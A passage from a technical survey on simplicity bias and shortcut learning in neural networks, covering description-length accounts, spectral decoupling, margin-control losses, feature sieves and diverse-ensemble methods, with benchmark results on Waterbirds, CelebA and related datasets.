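which is 0.469 bits for the background rule and 0.081 bits for the bird rule. The bird rule thus saves 0.388 bits per example and has to make up for an extra 900 bits, which takes $900/0.388 \approx 2{,}319$ examples. A third option is to use no rule and send each label as it is, at one bit per label.

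| Examples | No rule | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **100** | 147 | 1,008 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **569** | 1,081 |
| 2,319 | 2,319 | 1,188 | **1,187** |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,790 | **1,808** |

With fewer than 189 examples, the shortest description is the list of labels, which corresponds to memorizing them. From 189 examples, the background rule gives the shortest description, until the bird rule replaces it at 2,319. This second switch depends strongly on how reliable the background is. It would come at about 1,400 examples if the background were right 80% of the time, and at about 14,800 if it were right 98% of the time.

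To apply this to networks, Marty and colleagues need a value for $L(p)$. They use prequential coding, which predicts each label with a network trained only on the labels before it. If $p_i$ is the network that predicts label $i$ and $p_N$ is the final one, the description length is approximately

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\big).$$

This is the extra loss that accumulates while the network is still learning. A rule is simple in this sense if the network needs few examples to learn it. To measure a single feature, Marty and colleagues shuffle all the others, so that only that feature predicts the label.

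The definition resolves a difficulty with Paren's parity features, which are short to state but hard for networks to learn. A parity rule counts as complex under this definition because the network makes many errors before it finds the rule. But the definition also makes the theory less independent of what it explains, because the theory now uses the number of examples a network needs to learn a feature alone to predict how many it needs to prefer that feature over another. That prediction could still fail, since competition between features might slow learning in ways that measuring each feature separately would miss, as gradient starvation would.

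### When more data helps and when it hurts

Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits labeled by whether they were below 5. The images came from two environments, which could stand for two hospitals or two cameras. In one, red indicated the higher digits and green the lower ones. In the other, the colors were reversed.

In the first case, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so color alone gave the right label 75% of the time, while the digit, the core feature, always did. Networks relied on color when the training set was small and on the digit when it was larger. More data helps here because, over enough examples, the digit's higher accuracy outweighs its greater complexity.

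In their second case, the environments were equally common, so color alone did not predict the label. Because some labels were randomly changed, the digit predicted the label with at most 85% accuracy. Each image also had one of 100 watermarks in its last column of pixels, 50 for each environment. A network that memorized all 100 could identify the environment and then predict the label exactly from the color. Networks relied most on the digit with training sets of intermediate size. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which would fail in a new environment. More data hurt in this case because the most accurate rule on the training distribution was complex and unreliable elsewhere.

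If a dataset contains both a simple and a complex spurious feature, a model would rely on the simple one when the dataset is small, the core feature when it is larger, and the complex one when it is larger still. Collecting more images from the same sources can therefore move a model from the core feature to the complex shortcut. More varied sources would help when the model still relies on the simple shortcut, because they make that shortcut less predictive and so let the model switch to the core feature with less data.

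Marty and colleagues varied the noise and the number of watermark patterns. They compared the predicted switch point with the training set size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Noisier color led to an earlier switch to the digit, and more patterns delayed the switch to the watermarks. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas an ideal compressor would switch all at once. The theory also compares rules that each use separate features, while a real network can combine features.

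The evidence comes from networks with two hidden layers trained on small images with AdamW, a version of Adam. Estimating a description length requires training a new network at each of many dataset sizes, so larger tests take a lot of compute. Marty and colleagues did not vary the optimizer, so the experiments do not show whether networks trained with SGD or Muon would switch at a different dataset size. A different switching point would be consistent with the account because $L(p)$ depends on the learner. If SGD needs fewer examples than Muon to learn the digit when the pixel is faint, the digit has a shorter description for SGD.

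Maximum-margin theory can predict the opposite effect of more data. In the example with orthogonal core components, more data increased reliance on the spurious feature, because the description of the core rule grew with every new image and its added length was never offset. Marty and colleagues assume that the description has a fixed length, which is reasonable if the same rule about bills and feet applies to every bird. Paren's results fit this assumption, since networks trained on 80,000 examples learned the more predictive feature even when it was harder.

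Pretraining should make the network switch to the bird rule after fewer examples by shortening the rule's description. If pretraining covered 700 of the 1,000 bits in the worked example, the network would switch after about 516 examples instead of 2,319. This would fit the results of Kirichenko and colleagues with pretrained networks on Waterbirds. Marty and colleagues propose this explanation but trained all their own networks from random weights.

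## Training methods that change the loss or the features of a single model

If a theory correctly explains why networks neglect a core feature, changing the cause it identifies should make them use that feature. Researchers have tried limiting a network's confidence, erasing easy features from its early layers, and penalizing agreement with a much simpler model. However, rival theories often predict the same gain in accuracy, in which case the gain does not support one theory over the others.

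### Spectral decoupling

The starvation theorem applies to networks trained with the weight penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Under this penalty, a response of size $z_j$ to a feature of strength $s_j$ costs an amount proportional to $z_j^2/s_j^2$. Responding to a feature of strength 4 thus costs a sixteenth as much as responding equally to a feature of strength 1. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues remove this discount by penalizing the logits instead of the weights:

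$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2.$$

This is spectral decoupling. Equal responses now cost the same whatever the features' strengths. In the dual equation, the new penalty contributes a factor of $S^{-2}$, which cancels the $S^2$ that coupled the examples:

$$\dot\alpha = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac1\lambda\,\alpha\,U S^2 S^{-2} U^{\top}\right) = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

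Each example's error $\alpha_i$ no longer depends on the other examples if the model has enough parameters to give the training examples any combination of logits. In the earlier illustration with two data points, strengthening one feature no longer reduced the response to the other.

The decoupled equation is the same for every example, so all examples end up with the same error and the same margin. The common margin solves $\lambda m = 1/(1+e^m)$, which gives 3.36 for $\lambda = 0.01$. But equal margins do not always make the network rely more on the second feature. In the worked example with feature values of 4 and 1, the penalty would stop the logit at 3.36, and the strong feature would still supply 16/17 of it. The formal definition merges those two features into one direction, so the penalty has nothing to decouple.

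Pezeshki and colleagues first tested the penalty on adversarial perturbations. It barely changed a four-layer convolutional network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images (from 92.8% to 92.9%), but raised accuracy on perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on perturbed images rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. They chose $\lambda$ by the average of clean and perturbed accuracy. With the penalty, the images seem to lie farther from the decision boundary, but the experiment does not identify any neglected feature that the network started to use.

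Their test on Colored MNIST does involve a known shortcut, the digit's color. The network has to decide whether a digit is below 5, and a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Color agrees with the label in 80% of the training images from one environment, 90% of those from another, and 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% after ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. Invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation, which require each training image to be labeled with its environment, reached 67.1% and 68.7%.

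The penalized network still learned the color. On images without a digit, it followed the color as consistently as the ordinary network did, but with much less confidence. When a digit was present, its shape could therefore outweigh the color.

Starvation explains only part of this result. Color is the better predictor in training, so a classifier that made the best use of both features would follow color when the two disagree. The penalized network mostly followed the digit, and its training accuracy was 70.0%, versus 91.1% after ordinary training. It followed the digit partly because Pezeshki and colleagues used the test environment to choose the settings, including when to switch on the penalty (step 450). They note that ordinary overfitting also began at that step, so it might be possible to find the right step without such test images.

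On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The experiment used a variant that pulls the logits toward a target $\gamma$ instead of zero, with a separate $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for each hair color, and these four values were tuned for worst-group performance. Separate targets also counteract the shortage of blond examples. LaBonte and colleagues showed that balancing the classes can by itself raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA, so decoupling may account for only part of the gain.

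### Losses that favor equal margins

Puli and colleagues argue that models learn shortcuts because cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows. Their margin-control losses fall until the margin $m$ reaches a threshold and rise beyond it. In the table, $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ is the ordinary loss and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function.

| Loss | Value at margin $m$ |
|---|---|
| σ-damp | $\ell\big(m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))\big)$ |
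| σ-stitch | $\ell(m)$ up to $m=u$, then $\ell(2u-m)$ |
| marg-log | $\ell(m)+\lambda\log(1+m^2)$ |
| Spectral decoupling | $\ell(m)+\lambda m^2$ |

The first loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28\,T$, and the second at a margin of $u$. The fourth is the starvation theory's penalty, which Puli and colleagues reinterpret as a way to equalize margins.

In their linear task with fewer weights than examples, a model with equal margins on all examples cannot use the shortcut. Any weight on the shortcut would raise the margins of the majority examples and lower those of the exceptions, and there are too few noise features to cancel this difference exactly. In the version with 300 dimensions, all four losses reached about 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data, while ordinary training stayed below 40%. In a version with 800 dimensions, an ordinary weight penalty reached only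 about 50%, and larger penalties reduced accuracy, probably because the amplified shortcut needs only a small weight.

Puli and colleagues argue that starvation theory cannot explain why the logit penalty works on this task, because the theorem assumes that training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, and many pairs here have an inner product above 101. This objection to the theorem is fair, but the two explanations of the remedy are closer than the dispute suggests, because the decoupled equation itself makes all the margins equal.

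In overparameterized models, equal margins no longer guarantee that the classifier ignores the shortcut. In the earlier example with orthogonal core components, every training example has a margin of exactly 1, yet the shortcut contributes 0.4 of that margin on the majority examples. Many classifiers have equal margins, so this property alone does not determine which one training finds. In experiments, however, the margin-control losses brought a two-layer network with far more weights than its 3,000 training examples to 100% test accuracy, compared with less than 50% after 40,000 passes of ordinary training.

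### Tuning with and without group labels

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings. Puli and colleagues therefore tuned each method twice, once by worst-group accuracy on validation data and once by average accuracy with the classes weighted equally, which requires no group labels. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on CivilComments. For comparison, they included Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which use a first network's behavior to guess the groups and then train a second network. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs, with group-label tuning before the slash and label-free tuning after it.

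| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| marg-log | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
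| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

When tuned without group labels, all four margin-control losses still outperformed ordinary training, while Just Train Twice fell below it on two datasets. Waterbirds is a weak test of such tuning because its validation set is balanced, so relying on the background already lowers average accuracy. On CelebA, where the validation set keeps the training correlation, the four losses dropped by 4 to 11 points, while ordinary training dropped by 15.

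Ordinary training also did much better on CelebA than in most other papers, at least when Puli and colleagues tuned it with group labels. Only two of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay that they tried exceeded 60%. They suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing and so have a similar effect to margin control. Consistent with this explanation, the training loss in the best run stayed near 0.4 both on examples where the shortcut was right and on those where it was wrong.

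None of the losses in the table matched the 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA that Kirichenko and colleagues got by refitting the last layer on images balanced by group. If some group labels are available, using them directly seems to work better than changing the loss.

### Erasing easy features from early layers

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, start from the assumption that easy features appear in a network's early layers and crowd out harder ones later. Their method, SIFER, attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternates between two steps:

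1. The main network trains as usual, while the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate activations. Its gradients do not reach the main network, so it can only use features that are already there.
2. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and updates the layers before it to make its predictions uniform across the classes. This erases the features it was using.

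The position and depth of the auxiliary network determine how complex a feature it can find, and another setting controls how strongly the method erases that feature.

The controlled experiments had mixed results. In one, zeros were always red and ones always green in training. When the test colors were random, an ordinary network reached 57.0% accuracy and the sieve reached 99.5%. On the digit-and-photograph images, the ordinary network reached 58.1% and the sieve 62.4% when the test digits were random. When the photographs were random instead, the sieve's accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the network had stopped using the digit. Linear decoders also recovered more information about the photographs from its upper layers. But Shah and colleagues reached 95.4% by training on the photographs alone, so erasing the digit was not enough to make the network learn them well. Gradient starvation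 predicts that the photographs should become learnable once the digit no longer removes the error. The weak result does not refute that prediction, because the erasing steps also disturb early layers that the network needs to learn the photographs.

The gains on natural photographs were larger. BAR contains photographs of six activities. The training backgrounds always match the activity, such as rocks for climbing, and the test backgrounds never do. SIFER reached 72.1% accuracy when Tiwari and Shenoy chose its settings using images with unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training. Both methods did worse when the validation images came from the training set, but SIFER still led by 65.8% to 35.3%.

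That second result is consistent with the claim in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) that generalizing to a new distribution requires information beyond examples from the training distribution. The sieve's extra information is the assumption that a feature available early in the network is likely to be the wrong one.

On CelebA, accuracy on images that contradict the shortcut rose from 52.5% to 88.0%. Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings for CelebA by accuracy averaged over the four groups, which requires gender labels on the validation images, although they stress that they did not use knowledge of the spurious attribute.

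### Penalizing agreement with a simple model

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, first train a model $M_s$ that is too simple to learn the core feature well. They then train the final model $M$ on the loss

$$\text{ordinary loss} + \lambda\,\hat I(M; M_s \mid Y).$$

The penalty is the estimated conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the simple model's prediction gives about the final model's prediction among examples with the same label $Y$. Conditioning on the label excludes agreement that arises only because both models predict the label correctly. On Waterbirds, if the simple model used only the background, the penalty would be about 0.29 bits for a final model that copied it and zero for a perfect detector of the bird.

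The final model can also satisfy the penalty by memorizing the training images. If it classifies every one correctly, its predictions are constant within each class, so the mutual information is zero whatever features it uses. Vasudeva and colleagues estimate the penalty from predicted probabilities, which leaves some signal, but that signal fades as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Wald and colleagues found that another penalty likewise stopped working once models fit every training image.

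The method assumes that spurious features are simpler than core ones. Vasudeva and colleagues checked this by training simple models on each feature separately. On Waterbirds, a shallow convolutional network recognized backgrounds with 78.4% accuracy and birds with 60.4%. On CelebA, accuracy was 88.3% for gender and 84.3% for hair color, so the assumption barely holds there. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for settings chosen on group-labeled validation data.

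| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Mutual-information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 75.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 74.8% |

Vasudeva and colleagues say the method is not very effective on CelebA because the two features are similarly complex. But the penalty's gain over ordinary training was larger on CelebA (28 points) than on any other dataset in the table. Either the penalty does not need the spurious feature to be simpler, or much of the gain comes from something else. The second explanation is plausible because Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% on CelebA with well-tuned ordinary training.

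The penalty also worked against two shortcuts at once. On handwritten digits where both color and the position of a small patch were correlated with the label, test accuracy was 14.0% after ordinary training and 59.4% with the penalty. The highest possible accuracy was 75%.

These methods cannot be ranked by comparing results from different papers, because scores for the same method can differ between papers by as much as many of the reported gains. Just Train Twice scores 86.7% on Waterbirds in Vasudeva and colleagues' table and 71.7% in Puli and colleagues'. A ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, scores 24.9% on a set of difficult photographs in Tiwari and Shenoy's comparison and 32.6% in Vasudeva and colleagues'.

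In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022), Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues say that a network's last layer tends to select only a few of the simplest features, even when the layers below have learned diverse ones. They add a penalty that encourages the logits to retain enough information to reconstruct the features those layers learned. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) modifies the feature sieve and separately penalizes correlations between neurons, so that they learn different features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) changes the training data rather than the loss.

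### When the easy feature is the right one

The mutual-information penalty can be harmful when the core feature is the easy one. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces reliance on the spurious feature in a linear model with several normally distributed features, but only if the spurious feature has a better signal-to-noise ratio than any single core feature. Otherwise the simple model picks a core feature, and the penalty pushes the final model away from that feature. They acknowledge that reducing simplicity bias is not always desirable.

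Tuning can adapt the feature sieve to the right feature if the validation data show which feature that is. When Tiwari and Shenoy tuned the settings on images with random digits and informative colors, the resulting network followed color with 99.6% accuracy. The possible settings include no erasing, so tuning can turn the method off. If both features always agree in the validation images, those images provide no direct evidence about which feature to keep.

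Spectral decoupling is less exposed to this problem because it does not try to remove the easy feature. Pezeshki and colleagues compare shortcut learning to studying chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. They consider it harmless to learn to follow the arrows, as long as one also learns chess. Keeping both features can still cause errors when the easy one is reliable, because the harder feature can outweigh it. In Pezeshki and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, large values of $\lambda$ reduced accuracy on clean images.

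## Training methods that build several models relying on different features

When two features each predict every training label, researchers can train several models that fit the labels in different ways and use additional information to choose among them later, rather than suppress the easier feature. An ordinary ensemble, whose models differ only in their random starting weights, does not usually provide this variety because its models tend to rely on the same simple feature.

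### Penalizing aligned input gradients

A model's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so it indicates which parts the model uses. Teney and colleagues train $n$ classifiers $g_1,\dots,g_n$ at the same time and penalize pairs whose input gradients point the same way:

$$\sum_{i} \mathcal R(g_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{k} \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k).$$

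Here $\mathcal R(g_i)$ is the ordinary training loss of classifier $i$, and $h_k$ is training example $k$, as raw pixels or as the output of a shared feature extractor. The gradient is taken of the highest class score.

Suppose two features always agree in training, and two linear models each put a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second. The dot product of their input gradients is 1. If one model's weight moves to the second feature, the dot product falls to 0 and both models still fit every label. When the features disagree, the models give opposite answers, and if one of the features is the core feature, the model that uses it is right.

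To test the method, Teney and colleagues extended Shah and colleagues' digit-and-photograph images to collages of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, every block indicates the label. Each of four test sets keeps one block informative and randomizes the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in the collection on each test set.

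| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per block, other blocks randomized | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

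With 32 penalized models, all five runs recovered all four blocks, and each model tended to specialize in one. Recovery was incomplete for the harder blocks. The best of 96 models on the photograph block achieved about 63% of the possible improvement over chance. Picking the best model on the test set inflates any method's score, but the ordinary models were selected the same way and barely exceeded 50% accuracy on the three harder blocks. Spectral decoupling also stayed at chance on those blocks.

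Teney and colleagues first trained the models one after another, but despite much effort this worked less well than training them in parallel. Each new model differed only slightly from the previous ones. On the collages, it would use another pixel of the digit instead of moving to another block, even after a very large number of models. Their intuitive explanation is that parallel training constrains every pair of models at once, so the models have to spread out.

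The gains were small on natural photographs. Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on the features of a frozen ResNet-50 for the activity photographs in BAR. Penalizing similarity between the models raised the best classifier's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%, but spectral decoupling, which has no such penalty, reached 67.0%. On PACS, which tests a model on a visual style absent from training, such as sketches, the penalty raised the best model's average accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%.

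These figures come from whichever model scored best on the test images, so they are an upper limit on what a perfect selection rule could achieve. Teney and colleagues also took the models that did best on PACS paintings and used them to detect horses and people in a different dataset. The AUC was 0.797 with the penalty and 0.746 without it, so the advantage was not just a lucky fit to one test set.

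### Requiring disagreement on unlabeled images

Two other methods compare the models' answers instead of their gradients, using unlabeled images in which the features don't always predict the same label. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the idea with training photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that fits these photographs could label a cow on sand either way, and likewise a camel on grass, so there are four possible rules. The last column of the table gives the mutual information between each rule's answers and those of the animal rule, assuming that all four combinations of animal and background are equally common among the unlabeled images.

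| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the animal | cow | camel | 1 bit |
| Follow the background | camel | cow | 0 bits |
| "Cow" if either feature suggests it | cow | cow | 0.31 bits |
| "Camel" if either feature suggests it | camel | camel | 0.31 bits |

If one model follows the animal, a penalty on shared information therefore pushes the other toward the background. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, applies this penalty to several output layers, or heads, on top of one shared network. It minimizes

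$$\sum_i \mathcal L(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is each head's ordinary loss on the labeled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled images. The third keeps the proportion of each predicted label near an expected value $p(y)$, because a head that always predicted "cow" would have zero mutual information with every other head. Lee and colleagues aim for independent predictions rather than opposite ones, since a head that reverses another's predictions uses the same features.

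Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do ask for opposite answers. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first model normally. It then trains a second one on the labeled images with an added penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for each unlabeled image:

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to "cow". The penalty is 3.9 if both models put 99% on the same animal and close to zero if they confidently disagree.

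By these formulas, the two methods need different unlabeled images. Suppose the unlabeled set contains only cows on sand and camels on grass. The background rule contradicts the animal rule on every image, which is ideal for D-BAT but the worst case for DivDis, because perfectly opposite answers share a full bit of information. If the set contains all four combinations of animal and background, the background rule is ideal for DivDis, but D-BAT also pushes the second model to disagree with the first about cows on grass, which conflicts with the training labels.

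Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models together but found it unstable, so they train one after the other, which had failed for Teney and colleagues. The choice of penalty would explain the difference. A model that switches to another pixel of the same digit changes its input gradient completely but still gives the same answers on most unlabeled images, so switching does little to lower a penalty on agreement. In a two-dimensional example, D-BAT's second model learned the more complex of two boundaries that fit the data. Pagliardini and colleagues generated the extra inputs for this example by adversarial perturbation, so the method does not always need images from the setting where the model will be used.

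### Results with unlabeled data

Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, so that the background always matched the bird, and used the original validation images without labels. A DivDis network with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models and 33.4% for their version of Teney and colleagues' method. The second comparison puts that method at a disadvantage, since Teney and colleagues used 8 to 96 models. On the digit-and-photograph images, where the task was to classify by the photograph, DivDis exceeded 75%, while three methods that train a single model stayed at chance.

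The unlabeled images in the Waterbirds test suited DivDis, because bird and background are independent in the balanced validation set and the penalty is lowest when the models' predictions are independent. The gain was smaller for a natural shortcut in chest X-rays. Many images of a collapsed lung show the drain that treats it, and classifiers learn to look for the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737, even though the unlabeled images were sampled so that half showed a drain. On tumor images from hospitals outside the labeled set, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabeled data.

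On the original CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with the 81.1% that Lee and colleagues cite for Just Train Twice tuned with group labels. Gender alone predicts hair color poorly in CelebA, so there may be no second rule that fits the training data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that DivDis cannot produce diverse heads in that case.

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with the input-gradient penalty on the collages. At the original image size, four DivDis heads performed similarly to 16 separate models trained with the gradient penalty. When they doubled the width and height of the images, their version of the gradient method recovered only the digit, probably because more pixels make it easier for the models' gradients to differ even when the models use the same feature. DivDis still reached 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing, but only 52.7%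 on photographs. Unlike the gradient method, DivDis also used unlabeled collages in which the blocks no longer agreed.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that DivDis and D-BAT are both highly sensitive to architecture and pretraining method. It also notes that the DivDis experiments used a rebuilt version of Waterbirds, while the D-BAT experiments used an existing copy, so their published scores are not directly comparable.

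### Removing what earlier networks used

Sequential methods can also block features directly. OrthoP, an ensemble method from Morwani and colleagues, trains one network, removes from the input the main directions that network uses, and then trains a second. The resulting ensembles were significantly more robust to Gaussian noise. Such noise disturbs all features at once, so this result does not show what would happen if a shortcut's correlation with the label reversed. Removing a direction that combines several features can also remove part of the core feature.

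Yunis extends the idea from the input to every weight matrix. After each round of training, the method decomposes each matrix into singular directions, stores the three strongest on the input side and starts again from new random weights. In later rounds, it removes the stored directions from each gradient step,

$$\nabla W \;\leftarrow\; \nabla W\,(I - VV^{\top}),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the directions stored so far for that matrix. It applies the same projection to the weights themselves.

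Yunis tested this on the digit-and-photograph images with a four-layer fully connected network. In early rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while swapping the photograph had almost no effect. In late rounds, swapping the photograph raised the error rate to more than 60%, so the predictions had come to depend on it. Decoders fitted to the middle layers improved more modestly, from 65.1% to 69.3%.

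The strongest directions in the first layer initially detected whole digits, then finer and finer curves. The network began to use the photograph only once little of the digit was left. The early rounds resemble the failed sequential training of Teney and colleagues, but the projection removes directions permanently, so the networks eventually can no longer rely on the digit. The later networks made more errors on ordinary validation images. When Yunis treated each gradient as one long vector, ignoring its matrix structure, the networks did not learn the photographs.

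### Tests on larger networks

The projection did not help with larger image networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, then used a linear classifier on their combined features to classify CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy was 29.8% for ordinary ensembles and 30.4% for ensembles built by projection, a difference about the size of the uncertainty. Yunis states that the method fails at this scale and suggests this is because a network can satisfy the projection by storing the same feature in rearranged units, without adding anything new. Consistent with this explanation, the networks in a projected ensemble were about as similar to each other as those in an ordinary one.

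Accuracy rose to 35.7% with a different penalty, based on which images two networks represent as similar. Rearranging a network's units does not change this penalty. A single network four times as wide reached 25.1%. The test measures how many useful features an ensemble holds for a new task, not its resistance to a shortcut. It also does not require choosing among the models, since the new linear classifier learns from labeled CIFAR-100 images which features to use.

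Yunis found no such gain for language models after training ensembles of small transformers on simple stories and testing them on an encyclopedia written in simple English. The cross-entropy was 7.68 for ordinary ensembles and between 7.65 and 7.72 for those trained with diversity methods, with uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.05. These predictions are poor, roughly equivalent to guessing among 2,000 equally likely tokens if the loss uses natural logarithms, so the test may be too hard to reveal a useful difference. Giving some models more weight in the average did not help either. Yunis believes the main difficulty is telling which of the models' differing predictions are correct.

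### Choosing among the models

Every method in this family has the same difficulty. In the collages, four blocks with two classes each allow 16 combinations, and the training labels determine the answer for only two. The other 14 can have any answer, so $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ rules fit the training data perfectly, and only four of them follow a single block. A penalty on shared information does not exclude the rest. For example, the parity of three blocks fits the training labels and is independent of each single block. The methods presumably work because each network is still biased toward simple rules, so blocking one usually leads the network to learn another. That would also help explain why the results depend so much on architecture and pretraining.

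A validation set from the training distribution is not enough to choose among the models. Teney and colleagues point out that the labeled photographs in BAR could equally belong to a task of recognizing places rather than activities. They consider it an advantage to postpone using outside information, since a developer then needs it for a few models rather than for every training example.

The most direct way to choose among the heads is to label a few examples from where the model will be used. In DivDis, Lee and colleagues label the images on which the heads differ most and keep the head with the most correct answers. One label for a cow on sand is enough in the example with cows and camels, and one label was also enough in practice on the digit-and-photograph images. When the shortcut predicted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that used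 128 labels to train a network or refit its last layer.

More models make the choice harder if they are nearly equally good. Lee and colleagues prove that, to find the best of $N$ models with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen images, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the best model and the second best. For 64 models and a 95% chance of success, this is 63 labels if the difference is 50 points, but about 157,000 if it is one point. Choosing a model that is one point worse than the best costs little, but gains of that size are all that the gradient penalty offered on PACS.

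Someone who knows the task can instead choose between the models by inspecting them. Lee and colleagues used heat maps of the regions that influence each head's output. On a single training image, one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, which was enough to choose between them without new labels. This is easy when the features occupy separate halves of an image, but a heat map would be less helpful for separating shape from texture, since both cover the same object.

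Unlabeled images from the place of use show where the models disagree, but not which of them is right. Yunis also objects that developers may not know in advance where a model will be used. Pagliardini and colleagues propose using the disagreement as a warning, which doesn't require choosing between the models. If some rule is correct both in training and in use, the first model's error rate in use cannot exceed its largest possible disagreement with a rule that fits the training data. With cows and camels in equal mixture, the animal and background rules disagree on half of the images, so either could be wrong on up to half. On those images, averaging the two models gives a probability near 50%, whereas a single network that had learned the shortcut would be confidently wrong. The warning works only if the second model has found the feature that matters. If both models rely on the same shortcut,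 they will agree, and the average will be just as confident as either one.

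## Experiments on language models and reinforcement learning agents

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers, many of them small. A pretrained language model has already learned many features before it sees a new task, so how easily it learns a cue depends on its pretraining as well as on the text. In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to pursue a spurious feature.

### Extractability after pretraining

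After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT tends to predict that one sentence implies another if both use the same words. For example, it predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". This rule is correct for 90% of the training pairs with such overlap. Yet decoders can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the activations contain the information needed to avoid the mistake.

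Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that whether a model uses the core or the spurious feature depends on how extractable each feature is after pretraining and on the share of counterexamples, meaning training examples that contain the spurious feature without the core one. Extractability is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

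They measure a feature's extractability by its description length, using the same prequential coding as Marty and colleagues. A feature that a classifier learns from few examples has a short description. The relative extractability of the core feature is the spurious feature's description length divided by the core feature's, so it exceeds 1 when the core feature is easier to extract.

In a first experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether a sequence contained the number 2, which takes about 0.4 kilobits to describe, and the core feature varied.

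| Core feature | Description length (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
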